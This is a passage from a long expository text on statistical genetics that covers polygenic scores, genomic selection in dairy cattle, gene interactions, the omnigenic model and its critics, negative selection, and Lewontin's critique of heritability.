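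A score with a modest AUC may still be useful for people at the extremes. Mutations in the two BRCA genes, which greatly raise the risk of breast cancer, affect no more than a few women per thousand. Raben and colleagues estimate that ten times as many women without these mutations are at high risk for polygenic reasons, and they suggest offering them early screening. They also report that people at the 99th percentile for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, are about ten times as likely to have it. But with an AUC of 0.598, a woman at the 99th percentile for breast cancer has only about twice the average odds, assuming, as Raben and colleagues' model does, that scores follow bell curves of equal width in women with and without the disease.

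Larger studies may not raise these figures much. Henches and colleagues built scores for six common diseases, including breast cancer, from 35 GWAS of increasing size, using the same method and test groups throughout. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but the more recent and larger studies added much less. The formula above, in which all effects are additive, also predicts a slowdown, so the slowdown alone is not evidence for interactions. Álvarez-Castro (2026), in *Genes, environments, and traits*, nevertheless takes it as a sign that purely additive models are reaching their limit, and recommends his own model, which includes interactions. Henches and colleagues instead emphasize the variants that current scores miss.

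### The breeder's equation and dairy cattle

Farmers improved their animals for centuries without knowing any genes, and the breeder's equation describes how quickly this works:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, and the response is how far their offspring exceed it. Suppose a flock of sheep averages 4 kg of wool, the animals kept for breeding average 5 kg, and the heritability of wool weight is 0.4. The parents' 1 kg advantage comes partly from genes and partly from luck, such as better pasture, and they pass on only the genes. The next generation should therefore average 4.4 kg. In Galton's height data, children kept about two-thirds of their parents' advantage, which would mean a heritability of two-thirds if genes were the only reason children resemble their parents.

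Dairy farmers can't measure a bull's milk yield directly, so they traditionally judged him by his daughters, which according to Álvarez-Castro takes about five years. In 2001 Theo Meuwissen, Ben Hayes and Mike Goddard proposed genomic selection, which estimates the effects of variants across the whole genome in animals with known yields, then uses them to rank young animals by their DNA. According to *Comparing statistical learning methods for complex trait prediction from gene expression*, the result is technically the same as a polygenic score, though breeders use it for selection and doctors would use it for prevention. A pedigree gives two young full brothers the same prediction, but *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* explains that their DNA can distinguish them before either has a daughter.

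The advantage of genomic selection comes mostly from speed. Progress per year is proportional to the accuracy of selection divided by the length of a generation. Suppose that judging bulls by their daughters gives a correlation of 0.9 with their true genetic merit and makes a generation seven years long, while a genomic score gives a correlation of 0.7 but cuts the generation to two years. Progress from selecting bulls is then proportional to 0.9/7 = 0.13 with daughters and 0.7/2 = 0.35 with the genomic score, so the less accurate method is nearly three times as fast. These figures are illustrative, but *PGS-GS*, a paper on combining methods from human genetics and breeding, credits genomic selection with substantial gains, first in dairy cattle.

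Traits are also easier to predict in cattle than in people. Breeders use a few bulls very heavily, so the animals share long stretches of DNA and have fewer independent segments. *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity* uses 15,000 segments for Holsteins, the black-and-white dairy breed, and 5,000 for pigs and chickens. At a heritability of 0.5, a score for Holsteins would reach half its ceiling with 30,000 animals, compared with 120,000 people in the human example. However, accuracy declines with each generation unless breeders keep adding newly measured animals to the training data.

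Boyle and colleagues use a calculation about height to show how far selection could move a trait without a large change at any variant. Suppose that 100,000 variants affect height by 0.15 mm per copy, and that every "tall" allele becomes more common by half a percentage point, say from 50% to 50.5%. Each person has two copies of each variant, so the average person gains

2 × 100,000 × 0.005 = 1,000 tall alleles

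If people carried on average 1,000 more height-increasing variants, spread across 100,000 positions in the genome, and each added 0.15 mm, average height would rise by 15 cm, or about two standard deviations. A biologist looking for the gene that made the population taller would find nothing remarkable at any of those positions. Selection may also be limited because many variants affect several traits, so pushing one trait upwards can shift others. Boyle and colleagues leave open how many traits selection can change independently.

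### Where scores lose accuracy

A score built from Yengo and colleagues' height variants loses between half and three-quarters of its accuracy in people of non-European ancestry. One cause is that linkage disequilibrium differs between populations. If a variant in the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the causal variant in Europeans and 0.4 in another population, it captures 81% of the causal variant's contribution to variance in the first group and 16% in the second. Differences in allele frequency are another cause. A causal allele contributes only 36% as much variance at a frequency of 10% as it does at 50%, so it adds less to the score's accuracy in populations where it is rare.

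The regions around Yengo and colleagues' height variants held nearly all the common-variant heritability in every group, so mostly the same places in the genome seem to matter. Much of the loss of accuracy for height therefore probably comes from imperfect proxies and different variant frequencies, although the causal variants or the sizes of their effects could also differ between groups.

Accuracy can also vary with age among people of the same ancestry. Cesarini and Visscher report that the heritability of cognitive skills rises through childhood and adolescence, so a score whose weights are equally accurate at both ages should predict better in adults than in children. Suppose each allele has the same effect at both ages, but differences in upbringing make the total variance twice as large in children, so that heritability is 0.5 in adults and 0.25 in children. A score that explains 36%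 of the variance in adults will then explain only 18% in children. An allele's effect may also change with age, which would reduce accuracy further.

The LASSO score predicted height about equally well in both sexes, with a correlation of 0.656 with actual height in women and 0.657 in men. Education is more likely to show a gap, because schools' treatment of boys and girls changed greatly during the 20th century, as Cesarini and Visscher note. An allele that makes studying easier cannot add years at university for women whom universities refuse to admit. If such an allele adds 0.1 years of education per copy for men and 0.05 for women, it explains a quarter as much variance in education among women as among men, all else being equal.

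### Smaller effects within families

Some of the effects found in a GWAS shrink when siblings are compared, because the comparison removes differences between families. One such difference is the home, which parents' genes help shape. Suppose that each copy of an allele adds two weeks to its carrier's schooling, and that each copy in a parent adds one week to the child's schooling through the home, whether or not the child inherits it. A child with an extra copy got it from a parent, so in a GWAS of unrelated people the allele appears to add three weeks per copy. Siblings have the same parents, so the difference between them is only two weeks per copy, a third less than the GWAS estimate.

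Non-random mating and confounding by ancestry also inflate effects estimated between families. If tall people marry each other, a child who inherits one height-increasing allele tends to have inherited others as well, so the estimated effect of the first includes part of the effects of the others. Non-random mating also accounted for most of the gap between Wainschtein and colleagues' two heritability estimates for education.

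Raben and colleagues report that their scores worked almost as well between siblings as between strangers. The scores correctly predicted which of two siblings was taller about 80% of the time when their heights differed by at least two inches (5 cm). When only one sibling had a disease and only one had a high score, the affected sibling was the one with the high score in 70–90% of cases, depending on the disease. Two of the paper's four authors were affiliated with the company Genomic Prediction, and the paper discusses choosing among embryos by their scores, which requires the scores to predict differences between siblings. The results for height are plausible because additive effects account for most of the variance in height in DNA-based studies, but it would be unwise to assume the same for education.

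Even with correct weights, selecting among siblings has less effect than selecting among strangers, because siblings draw from the same two parents and their scores vary only about 0.7 times as much. If the score's correlation with height is 0.64 and height has a standard deviation of 7 cm, the highest-scoring of five embryos would be expected to grow about 3.7 cm taller than the average of the five.

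### Do interactions improve the prediction?

Neural networks can represent interactions that a weighted sum cannot, so researchers can use them to test the additive model. If the effect of one allele depends heavily on others, a network trained on enough data should predict better than a polygenic score.

In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict 28 traits in up to 125,000 people from the UK Biobank. They trained each network twice, once normally and once without its activation functions, the steps that let a network represent anything beyond a weighted sum. The normal networks did better than the linear ones by a median of 6.9%, but reached only 93.2% of the accuracy of ordinary polygenic scores. When given environmental information such as lifestyle, the networks still did worse, reaching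 94.9% of the accuracy of a linear model with the same information.

The small advantage of nonlinear networks over linear ones is hard to interpret because of linkage disequilibrium. Two measured variants can together be a better proxy for an unmeasured causal variant than either is alone, and a network can fit this pattern as though the two interacted. Kelemen and colleagues tried to limit the problem by multiplying the allele counts by weights from existing scores before using them as network inputs. In simulations without this correction, nonlinear networks outperformed linear ones by 3.7% even on traits with no interactions.

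The comparison with ordinary scores has its own weaknesses. The weights in those scores came from other studies, each with at least 50,000 participants, while the networks trained on about 75,000 people. The networks received the same weights as part of their input, but a large network may still have needed more data. Of the 28 traits, 21 were cancers, in which mutations acquired during life play a large part.

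Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues (2023), in *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, reached a different result for inflammatory bowel disease. They had DNA sequences of the protein-coding genes from 3,318 patients and 480 people without the disease. They counted the variants of each type in each gene and gave a network these counts instead of 1.7 million separate variants. The network connected the genes to a small layer of units representing known biological pathways. Its AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.728 for the best additive model. It did better than the additive model only when trained on about 3,000 people or more. Verplaetse and colleagues take this as a sign that additive models look best mainly because data sets are too small.

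The evidence for interactions between genes is weaker than the headline result. A simpler network, which could combine variants within a gene but only add up the contributions of different genes, had an AUC of 0.753. Interactions between genes therefore account for at most 0.005 of the 0.030 improvement in AUC, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. Connecting genes to the pathway units at random worked as well as using the known pathways. The additive model was also not a standard polygenic score, because the sequences included only 42% of the variants that GWAS had linked to the disease.

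Neural networks have done better in other studies. *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics* reports that one beat LASSO by 0.04 in AUC at predicting type 1 diabetes. In *Deep learning for polygenic prediction*, Grealey, Abraham and colleagues simulated 60 traits with varying amounts of interaction. Penalized linear regression was the best method overall, but the networks improved most as the sample grew from 10,000 to 100,000 people. A weighted sum is still hard to improve on for most traits at current sample sizes, but interactions may be worth modelling for some diseases, and for more of them as data sets grow.

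### Why addition works when genes interact

An additive score needs only the average effect of each allele, and strongly interacting parts can have large average effects. Suppose a cell makes a product only if two proteins both work, and each protein works in 90% of people, independently of the other. Neither protein does anything alone, so the effect is purely an interaction, yet a model that just adds a contribution from each protein explains 95% of the variance in whether people make the product. This is because almost everyone in whom one protein fails has a working version of the other, so a failure in either one nearly always has the same effect.

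The result depends on the frequencies. If each protein works in half the population, the additive model explains 67% of the variance. At the same frequencies, it explains none of the variance if the cell makes the product only when exactly one of the proteins works, because each protein then helps as often as it harms. A polygenic score would fail on interactions of this kind. Verplaetse and colleagues built networks that could represent such interactions, but these predicted bowel disease no better than the network that could not. Kelemen and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which a trait came entirely from four-way interactions, and normal networks still did only about 10% better than linear ones.

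Small effects also make additive models more accurate. Suppose each tall allele increased height by a fraction of a percent instead of adding a fixed amount. People's heights typically differ from the average by only about 4%, and over that narrow a range, multiplying and adding give almost the same answer. If all of that variation were genetic, an additive model would still capture 99.9% of it.

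An interaction between variants is much harder to estimate than the average effect of a single variant. A million variants form about 500 billion pairs, and most combinations of uncommon alleles occur in few people. A model that ignores interactions can therefore predict better than one that includes them, even when the interactions are real.

Good additive prediction is therefore weak evidence about how genes work together. Interaction between genes also helps explain why scores predict less accurately in other populations. In the first example, a person who lacks one protein is 90 percentage points less likely to make the product. In a population where the other protein works in only half of people, the same lack lowers the chance by 50 points. The correct weight for the allele is nearly halved, although the chemistry inside the cell is the same.

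## The omnigenic model: core and peripheral genes

A polygenic score can predict height without explaining why so many variants affect it. These variants are spread across the genome rather than concentrated near genes that matter for bone and cartilage, the tissues that growth depends on. To explain this, the omnigenic model proposes that a trait depends directly on a limited set of core genes. Nearly all the other genes active in the relevant cells, called peripheral genes, affect the trait slightly by influencing the core genes.

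### How widely the effects are spread

Boyle and colleagues reanalysed the 2014 GWAS of height, which had 697 significant associations. They modelled the results as a mixture of variants with no association and variants with some association, however weak, and estimated that 62% of common variants are associated with height. Most of these variants have no effect on height themselves but are in linkage disequilibrium with one that does. Variants correlated with more neighbours were more likely to have an association, and from this pattern they estimated that about 3.8% of variants are causal. The two percentages are compatible because, if 3.8% of variants are causal and they lie at random, a cluster of 25 correlated variants has a 62% chance of containing at least one.

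To check that the weak associations were more than noise, they took the allele at each variant that the GWAS had linked to greater height and measured its effect in a separate, smaller data set. If the associations were noise, these effects would average zero. The average was positive even for variants with *p*-values as large as 0.5, far too high to count as findings in a GWAS. The median variant was associated with a difference of 0.14 mm in height, compared with 1.43 mm for the median significant variant. From several lines of evidence, they estimated that more than 100,000 variants independently affect height.

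The later GWAS of 5.4 million people suggests that the effects are somewhat less widespread. Boyle and colleagues concluded that most 100,000-letter stretches of DNA contain a variant that affects height. The genome has about 30,000 such stretches, so the 12,111 variants that Yengo and colleagues found can lie in at most 40% of them. The regions around those variants account for essentially all the heritability due to common variants, so common variants elsewhere can't add much. Even so, those regions cover a fifth of the genome, which is a lot for one trait.

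Cells pack away much of their DNA and leave other parts, called active chromatin, open to the molecules that regulate genes. Boyle and colleagues looked at schizophrenia and two immune diseases, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis. The clearest biological pattern was that variants contributed to heritability if they were in chromatin that is active in the relevant cells, and contributed little or nothing if they were in inactive chromatin. Whether the chromatin was active only in those cells or in most of the body made no significant difference, except in rheumatoid arthritis. Genes expressed specifically in the brain contributed more to schizophrenia per variant than broadly expressed genes did, but broadly expressed genes contributed more in total because there are so many of them.

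They then grouped genes by function. Relevant categories, such as "immune response" for Crohn's disease, accounted for somewhat more of the heritability than their size would suggest, but not the far larger share expected if the variants were concentrated in relevant pathways. A category's share depended mostly on how many genes it contained, and for all three diseases the largest contributor was the largest category, protein binding. Studies of rare mutations in schizophrenia repeatedly implicated genes that work at synapses, the connections between neurons, but the 108 places in the genome that a GWAS had linked to the disease showed no significant concentration in any category.

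### The argument from dense networks

The omnigenic model accounts for this pattern with three premises:

1. Only a modest number of genes affect a given trait directly.
2. Regulation inside cells is so densely connected that a change in almost any active gene slightly alters the activity of some core gene.
3. Peripheral genes greatly outnumber core genes, perhaps by 100 to 1 or more.

If so, peripheral genes can account for most of the heritability even though each has a tiny effect. For example, if a trait has 100 core genes that contribute 1 unit of variance each and 10,000 peripheral genes that contribute 0.04 units each, the core genes contribute 100 units and the peripheral genes 400. Genes with no direct role in the trait then account for 80% of the genetic variance. Because variance is proportional to the square of the effect, each peripheral gene in this example has a fifth of the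 effect of a core gene. If each had only a tenth of the effect, the peripheral genes would still contribute half of the variance.

The premise about dense connections needs the most support. For it, Boyle and colleagues cite research on "small-world" networks, in which a few long-range links put any two points within a few steps of each other. If 20 genes regulate each gene, up to 400 genes are two steps away from a given core gene and 8,000 are three steps away. But a short path doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect. If all genes vary equally and each step passes on 10% of a change, the 8,420 genes within three steps together contribute only a quarter as much variance as the core gene itself. If each step passes on 30%, they contribute nearly 11 times as much. The argument therefore depends on how quickly effects fade across the network, and Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that little is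 known about this.

In its strongest form, the model implies that every variant that alters gene regulation in the relevant cells has some effect on the trait. Boyle and colleagues propose looking for exceptions, but no study can show that an effect is exactly zero. Researchers can more easily test how much of the heritability comes from peripheral genes, but they need to know which genes are core.

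### What makes a gene a core gene

Boyle and colleagues suggested several definitions of core genes. Under the most formal one, once we know the DNA and expression levels of the core genes, those of the peripheral genes add no information about the trait. Core genes could also be defined as the genes that affect the trait most when a mutation damages or deletes them, or as the genes whose connection to the trait biologists can explain.

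In *The Omnigenic Model*, a reply to early commentators, Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) said they had left the definition of core genes open because no single definition seemed likely to suit every trait. If a precise definition was needed, they suggested the one based on screening off, and added that the core should be the smallest set of genes that satisfies it. Without this last requirement, the set of all genes would qualify.

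The same gene can be core under one definition and peripheral under another. The protein PCSK9, for example, breaks down the receptors that clear LDL cholesterol from the blood. Its gene looks core because the protein is an important drug target and its connection to cholesterol is easy to explain. In *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) define a core gene more strictly, as one whose product affects the trait without acting through the regulation of another gene. They count PCSK9 as peripheral because it acts by regulating the LDL receptor, though they admit that it is tempting to call it core.

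Another drawback of the definition based on explanation is that a gene could become core because a biologist published a paper about it, even though nothing in the cell had changed. The definition based on damage is easier to apply, but it could include regulators that affect the trait only through many other genes.

Some traits may have no core genes. The commentator Xin He proposed that variants might shift the overall state of a cell and so change disease risk without acting through particular core genes. Boyle and colleagues called this a plausible alternative that could be true alongside their own model.

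### How shared regulation amplifies small effects

Liu and colleagues turned the omnigenic model into equations, using what geneticists know about gene expression. A variant close to a gene can alter that gene's expression, which is called a cis effect. A variant elsewhere in the genome can have a trans effect, altering the gene's expression indirectly, for instance by changing the amount of a protein that switches the gene on. Trans effects account for an estimated 60–90% of the heritability of gene expression in studies of humans, mice, flies and yeast, and Liu and colleagues use 70% as a round figure. Yet individual trans effects are so weak that only a handful reached significance in blood samples from 913 people. A very large number of them must therefore act on a typical gene.

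In their model, the trait is a weighted sum of the expression levels of *M* core genes:

trait = *μ* + *γ*₁(*x*₁ − *x̄*₁) + … + *γ*ₘ(*x*ₘ − *x̄*ₘ) + *e*

Here *x*₁ is a person's expression level of core gene 1, *x̄*₁ is the population average, and *γ*₁ is the change in the trait per unit of expression. Peripheral genes have no terms of their own because they affect the trait only by changing the expression of core genes. As Liu, Li and Pritchard (2018) noted in a preprint of the paper, replacing each *x* with the effects of the variants that influence it gives something much like a polygenic score. A polygenic score, however, combines all of a variant's routes to the trait into a single weight, so it can be accurate without showing which core genes the variant acts through.

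The genetic variance of the trait then has three parts:

Σ *γ*ⱼ² *V*ⱼ(cis) + Σ *γ*ⱼ² *V*ⱼ(trans) + Σ *γ*ⱼ*γ*ₖ*C*ⱼₖ

*V*ⱼ(cis) and *V*ⱼ(trans) are the variances in the expression of core gene *j* due to cis and trans effects. *C*ⱼₖ is the genetic covariance between core genes *j* and *k*, which measures how much the same variants change the expression of both genes together. The last sum runs over all pairs of different core genes and counts each pair twice, once in each order.

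Suppose a trait has 100 core genes, each with *γ* = 1 and a genetic variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from cis effects and 0.7 from trans effects. If the core genes vary independently, the covariances are zero and cis effects account for 30 of 100 units of variance, or 30%. If the average covariance is instead 0.05, the 100 × 99 = 9,900 covariance terms add 495 units. Almost all of this added variance comes from trans effects, because a variant is rarely close to two core genes. The total rises to 595, and the cis share falls to 30/595, or about 5%. Nearly all the heritability would then come from variants far from the core genes, even though the core genes are only weakly correlated with each other.

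A single variant affects a trait more when its effects on core genes push the trait in the same direction. Suppose a variant changes the expression of each of the 100 core genes by 0.01. If half the changes raise the trait and half lower it, they cancel out. If the directions are random, the typical total is 0.1. If all the changes raise the trait, the total is 1, which contributes 100 times as much variance as in the random case. Liu and colleagues call a gene with such coordinated effects a peripheral master regulator. Their examples include *KLF14*, where a variant associated with type 2 diabetes affects the expression of 385 other genes in fat tissue.

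It isn't yet clear that core genes vary together in this way. Liu and colleagues cite data in which the 10% of gene pairs with the most similar expression had an average genetic correlation of 0.12. If 10% of core gene pairs were correlated this strongly in the right direction and the rest not at all, the cis share in the example would be 14%. But positive and negative genetic correlations were about equally common in the data. If their signs were unrelated to the genes' effects on the trait, the covariance terms would cancel out and the cis share would stay at 30%. Liu and colleagues consider coordinated regulation likely but say it needs further study.

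LDL cholesterol is one of the few traits for which geneticists can name many of the core genes. They identified some of these, including the LDL receptor gene, by studying single-gene disorders. A GWAS of LDL levels found 57 significant regions, which include seven of the ten genes known to cause single-gene disorders of LDL cholesterol. Together, the 57 regions explain only about 20% of the heritability, while all the variants a GWAS can capture explain about 80%. Under the omnigenic model, much of the difference comes from trans effects on the core genes, although these figures alone don't establish that the remaining variants act that way.

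### Network pleiotropy

Pleiotropy is the influence of one variant on several traits. Many traits depend on the same cells, so if gene regulation is densely connected, a variant that alters one trait will usually alter others slightly too. Boyle and colleagues call this network pleiotropy, and it doesn't require one trait to cause another.

Traits that share variants in this way may still have no genetic correlation. Suppose four variants change trait A by +1, +1, −1 and −1, and trait B by +1, −1, +1 and −1. Every variant affects both traits, but the direction of its effect on A doesn't predict the direction of its effect on B. If the two traits share core genes, or if the same regulators control their core genes, the directions are more likely to match and the traits will be correlated.

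Network pleiotropy could mislead researchers who use Mendelian randomization, a method that treats genetic variants as natural experiments. If alleles that raise cholesterol also raise the risk of heart disease, researchers using this method take that as evidence that cholesterol causes heart disease. They assume that the alleles affect the disease only through cholesterol, but network pleiotropy lets the alleles affect it in other ways. Boyle and colleagues leave open whether these other effects are strong enough to matter in practice.

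### Are there only a few core genes?

Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues (*Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*, 2018) accept that common diseases are highly polygenic and that gene regulation matters, but they doubt that only a few genes have a central role. Most healthy people carry about 100 gene-disabling mutations, which suggests that the body has many back-up systems. A disease may therefore have a great many core genes, and at some point that becomes indistinguishable from having none. If half of all active genes were core, calling them core would barely simplify the explanation.

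Liu and colleagues later conceded part of this. They expect schizophrenia to have very many core genes, none with a large effect by itself. Their equations still work with thousands of core genes, but the premise that core genes are few then holds for only some traits.

Another objection, from Wray and colleagues, is that heritability may appear only weakly concentrated in relevant categories of genes because biologists know so little about what genes do. Standard lists of synaptic genes, for example, bear little resemblance to what specialists know about synapses, so a gene that looks irrelevant to schizophrenia may turn out to be central. This is a serious problem for any attempt to sort genes by function. However, Liu and colleagues point out that experiments that disable genes one at a time across the genome often find much stronger concentrations in functional categories than GWAS do.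 Errors in the categories should weaken both kinds of result, so they probably don't explain the whole difference.

Wray and colleagues also consider the word "omnigenic" unnecessary, because Fisher's infinitesimal model already assumes that every place in the genome affects a trait. Earlier commentators had made a similar point about "polygenic". Boyle and colleagues answered that people use "polygenic" for anything from 20 genes to all of them, so a separate word for the extreme case is useful. They also stressed that their model proposes a mechanism, which Fisher's does not. One could accept that nearly all genes matter while rejecting the model's claim that most of them act through a small core.

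The dispute affects which studies to fund. Boyle and colleagues recommended sequencing the protein-coding parts of the genome to find rare, damaging mutations, since these should point to core genes. Wray and colleagues replied that such studies had been too small. One with 4,877 schizophrenia patients found no gene with a significant excess of rare mutations. For a disease that affects 1% of people, an allele with a frequency of 0.1% must nearly triple the odds of disease to be as detectable as one with a frequency of 50% that raises the odds by 10%. Wray and colleagues preferred to enlarge GWAS first. They added that a variant's effect size is a poor guide to its gene's medical importance, since many approved drugs act on genes where common variants have only small effects.

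Their remaining argument is about individuals. They imagine a disease with 100 risk variants, each with a risk allele frequency of 10%, so that the average person carries 20 risk alleles. Patients carry more, but hardly any two have the same combination. Even if ten of these variants were in core genes, about one in eight people in the general population would carry none of those ten risk alleles. A core gene that explains the disease in general might therefore have little to do with why a particular patient has it.

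### Natural selection as a rival explanation

The omnigenic model explains why so many genes have some effect, but it doesn't fully explain why variants in the most important genes contribute so little. One reason is natural selection. A mutation that badly disrupts an important gene tends to leave its carriers with fewer children, so it stays rare or disappears.

A GWAS then understates the harmful mutation's importance because the mutation is rare. A mutation that changes height by 10 mm per copy but has a frequency of 0.1% explains about as much variance in height as a variant with a frequency of 50% and an effect of 0.63 mm per copy, so a GWAS would make the two genes look equally important. If the harmful mutation had also reached a frequency of 50%, it would explain 250 times as much variance.

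In *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection*, O'Connor, Schoech and colleagues (2019) suggest that relatively few genes have critical effects on most traits. They suggest that selection removes common variation from those genes and leaves heritability spread over thousands of less important ones, a process they call flattening.

To test this, they estimated an effective number of variants, which measures how evenly variants share the heritability by giving more weight to those that explain more. A simple count of variants with an effect would depend on how small an effect the study can detect. In its simplest form, the effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If 4 variants each explain a sixth of the heritability and 96 others divide the remaining third equally, the effective number is about 9, although 100 variants have an effect.

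For most of the 33 traits studied, the effective number of common variants was between 500 and 20,000. It was about 3,600 for height, 14,000 for schizophrenia and only 10 for red hair. The figure for height is compatible with the estimate of more than 100,000 causal variants, since most of those would have effects too small to add much to it.

If selection causes flattening, heritability should be more evenly spread among common variants than among less common ones, because harmful mutations rarely become common. O'Connor and colleagues compared variants with frequencies above 5% with those between 0.5% and 5%. Across 15 traits, polygenicity was 3.9 times higher among the common variants, after adjusting for the number of variants in each group. They knew of no explanation for this difference other than selection.

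They expect a much larger difference between common variants and new mutations, but a GWAS cannot measure this directly. They simulated 20,000 genes, 5% of which had effects ten times as large as the rest, and made selection stronger on genes with larger effects. In their evolutionary models, common variants were at least 30 times as polygenic as new mutations. The conclusion that traits would be orders of magnitude less polygenic without selection therefore rests partly on modelling assumptions. Flattening did not occur in another version of the model, where selection on a gene was unrelated to its effect on the trait.

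It therefore matters how closely selection follows a gene's effect on a trait. *Widespread signatures of natural selection across human complex traits* supports the general pattern, reporting larger effects at rarer variants for many traits. It models the average squared effect as proportional to [2*p*(1 − *p*)]<sup>*S*</sup>, with *S* at about −0.6 for most traits. A variant with a frequency of 1% then typically has an effect 2.6 times as large as one with a frequency of 50%, but explains only about a quarter as much variance. According to the paper, *S* alone is not enough to determine the strength of selection. Koch and Sunyaev (2021) add in *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation* that selection on variants found by GWAS acts partly through their effects on other traits. Such selection could flatten heritability less if it is only loosely related to the trait under study.

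Selection and dense networks are compatible explanations of polygenicity. Selection can hide important genes, but it can't make a variant in an irrelevant gene affect the trait, so something must still connect thousands of genes to it. O'Connor and colleagues accept that biological complexity contributes to polygenicity, and Liu and colleagues accept that selection reduces the contribution of the most important genes. The two groups differ in emphasis, which affects what one should conclude from a GWAS. If flattening is strong, a trait can have a fairly simple biological basis even though its heritability is extremely diffuse.

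### Tests of the model

One way to test the omnigenic model is to study traits whose biology is well understood. A disease such as diabetes depends on several simpler traits, including blood lipids, body fat and the function of insulin-producing cells, so it might be polygenic merely because it combines them. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* examined simpler traits, including the level of urate, a waste product in the blood. It found signals at core genes and pathways, but also a highly polygenic background. Combining several traits is therefore unlikely to fully explain polygenicity.

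This result fits the omnigenic model, but it doesn't show that the background variants act through the core genes. *Genome-wide aggregated trans-effects on risk of type 1 diabetes* sets out a more direct test. If a gene's expression affects disease risk and most of the heritability of that expression comes from trans effects, the disease should be more strongly associated with the sum of those trans effects than with variants near the gene. Researchers can add up the weak trans effects on each gene and test whether the total is associated with the disease. A strong association would suggest that the gene is a core gene, even if no individual trans effect was significant.

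*Imputed gene associations identify replicable trans‐acting genes enriched in transcription pathways* used blood samples to identify trans-acting genes, which affect the expression of distant genes. These genes had stronger associations with height, blood cell counts, asthma and lupus than background genes. The omnigenic model predicts this, but so would any account in which such regulators are important. The method also finds the regulators whose effects are easiest to detect, whereas the model attributes most heritability to a far larger number of weak ones.

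Yeast is easier to study because researchers can cross two strains and measure gene expression in many offspring. *Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression* found that 90% of the trans effects it detected came from hotspots, places in the genome that influence many genes. Some hotspots altered the expression of most of the yeast's genes. This supports the idea that a change in one place can spread through a whole network, but it also suggests that trans effects may be much less evenly distributed than the omnigenic model implies.

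Nobody yet knows whether human cells have such dominant hotspots. Early searches in the same yeast cross found only eight, each affecting at most a few dozen genes, and their importance became clear only with more data. If larger human studies find similar hotspots, researchers could explain much of the influence of peripheral genes by studying a limited number of regulators. They would have to trace thousands of weak effects through the network if trans effects in humans are spread more evenly.

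## What statistical association explains, and how mechanisms have been recovered from it

For most of the 12,111 variants associated with height, geneticists cannot say what the variant does, even though they can predict height fairly well from all of them together. Whether they have explained height depends on what one expects of an explanation. At least four different achievements go by that name:

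1. predicting a trait, as a polygenic score does
2. apportioning a trait's variance between genetic differences and everything else, as a heritability estimate does
3. identifying a cause, which is something that would change the trait if it changed and nothing else did
4. describing how a cause works, as biologists can for the CFTR gene and the chloride channels that fail in cystic fibrosis

Researchers often have one of these without the others. A variant in linkage disequilibrium with a causal neighbour helps predict a trait but doesn't cause it. Yang's method apportioned the variance of height without identifying any specific variant. Comparisons of siblings can show that a stretch of DNA affects how long people stay in school without showing how. Biologists know in detail how CFTR works, but can't always predict how ill a patient with a particular mutation will become.

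### Analysing variance is not analysing causes

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 article by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (Lewontin, reprinted 2006), argued that people were treating the apportioning of variance as if it identified causes. It compares joint causes with two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who contributed more by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick. Likewise, it makes no sense to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

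Geneticists get around this by asking about differences: how much of the variation in height goes along with genetic differences? Lewontin's complaint is that this replaces the original question with another one, almost without anyone noticing. A gene's share of the variance depends on how much the gene varies in the population as well as on what it does. Take a gene that bones can't grow without, and suppose that everyone has two working copies, so that the working allele has a frequency of 1. The formula from Fisher's model then gives

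2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² = 2 × 1 × 0 × *a*² = 0

however large the effect *a* may be. The gene is indispensable, but it explains none of the variance in height, and no GWAS will ever list it. A small genetic variance may therefore mean that genes have little influence on a trait, or that everyone carries the same versions of the genes that influence it most. Lewontin points out that the analysis of variance can't distinguish these two cases.

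The result also depends on which environments the population happens to live in. Lewontin thought geneticists should study the norm of reaction instead, which is the trait value that each genotype produces in each environment. Here is one for two imaginary varieties of wheat, with heights in centimetres:

| | 15 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Variety B | 40 | 50 | 60 |

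Suppose farmers grow equal amounts of both, with 80% of each variety at 20 °C and 10% at each of the other temperatures. Both varieties then average 50 cm, so the genetic variance and heritability are zero. The total variance is 10 cm², all of it from temperature and the different ways the varieties respond to it. If the climate then warms until every field is at 25 °C, heritability rises from 0 to 1 and the total variance rises to 25 cm², even though temperature no longer varies.

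Lewontin reproduces real norms of reaction for the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures. Many of the genotypes' curves cross, and some genotypes are far more sensitive to temperature than others. Researchers can't draw such curves for complex human traits because they can't test the same genotype in many environments.

Heritability is therefore a poor guide to what an intervention could achieve. Lewontin notes that a trait can have a heritability of 1 today and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Phenylketonuria, for example, is a single-gene disorder that damages the brain, but a special diet started soon after birth largely prevents the damage. In another of his examples, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and discrimination lowers income. A geneticist who analysed the variance would find only that income is heritable.

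Lewontin allowed an exception for traits whose genetic and environmental effects simply add up. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so the analysis of variance does describe how the trait works. He also accepted that geneticists can predict the response to selection from the additive part of the variance, as breeders do. But for human genetics, he recommended giving up the "endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

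Yang's heritability estimate for height was useful for planning research, because it correctly suggested that larger studies would find more variants. But Lewontin was right that such an estimate can't show how to change anyone's height. More than 30 years after Lewontin's article, Northcott extended the criticism and argued that the analysis of variance is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes in general. In *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, Freese (2006) thought that much discussion of genes and human outcomes still overlooked what Lewontin got right.

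### The gloomy prospect

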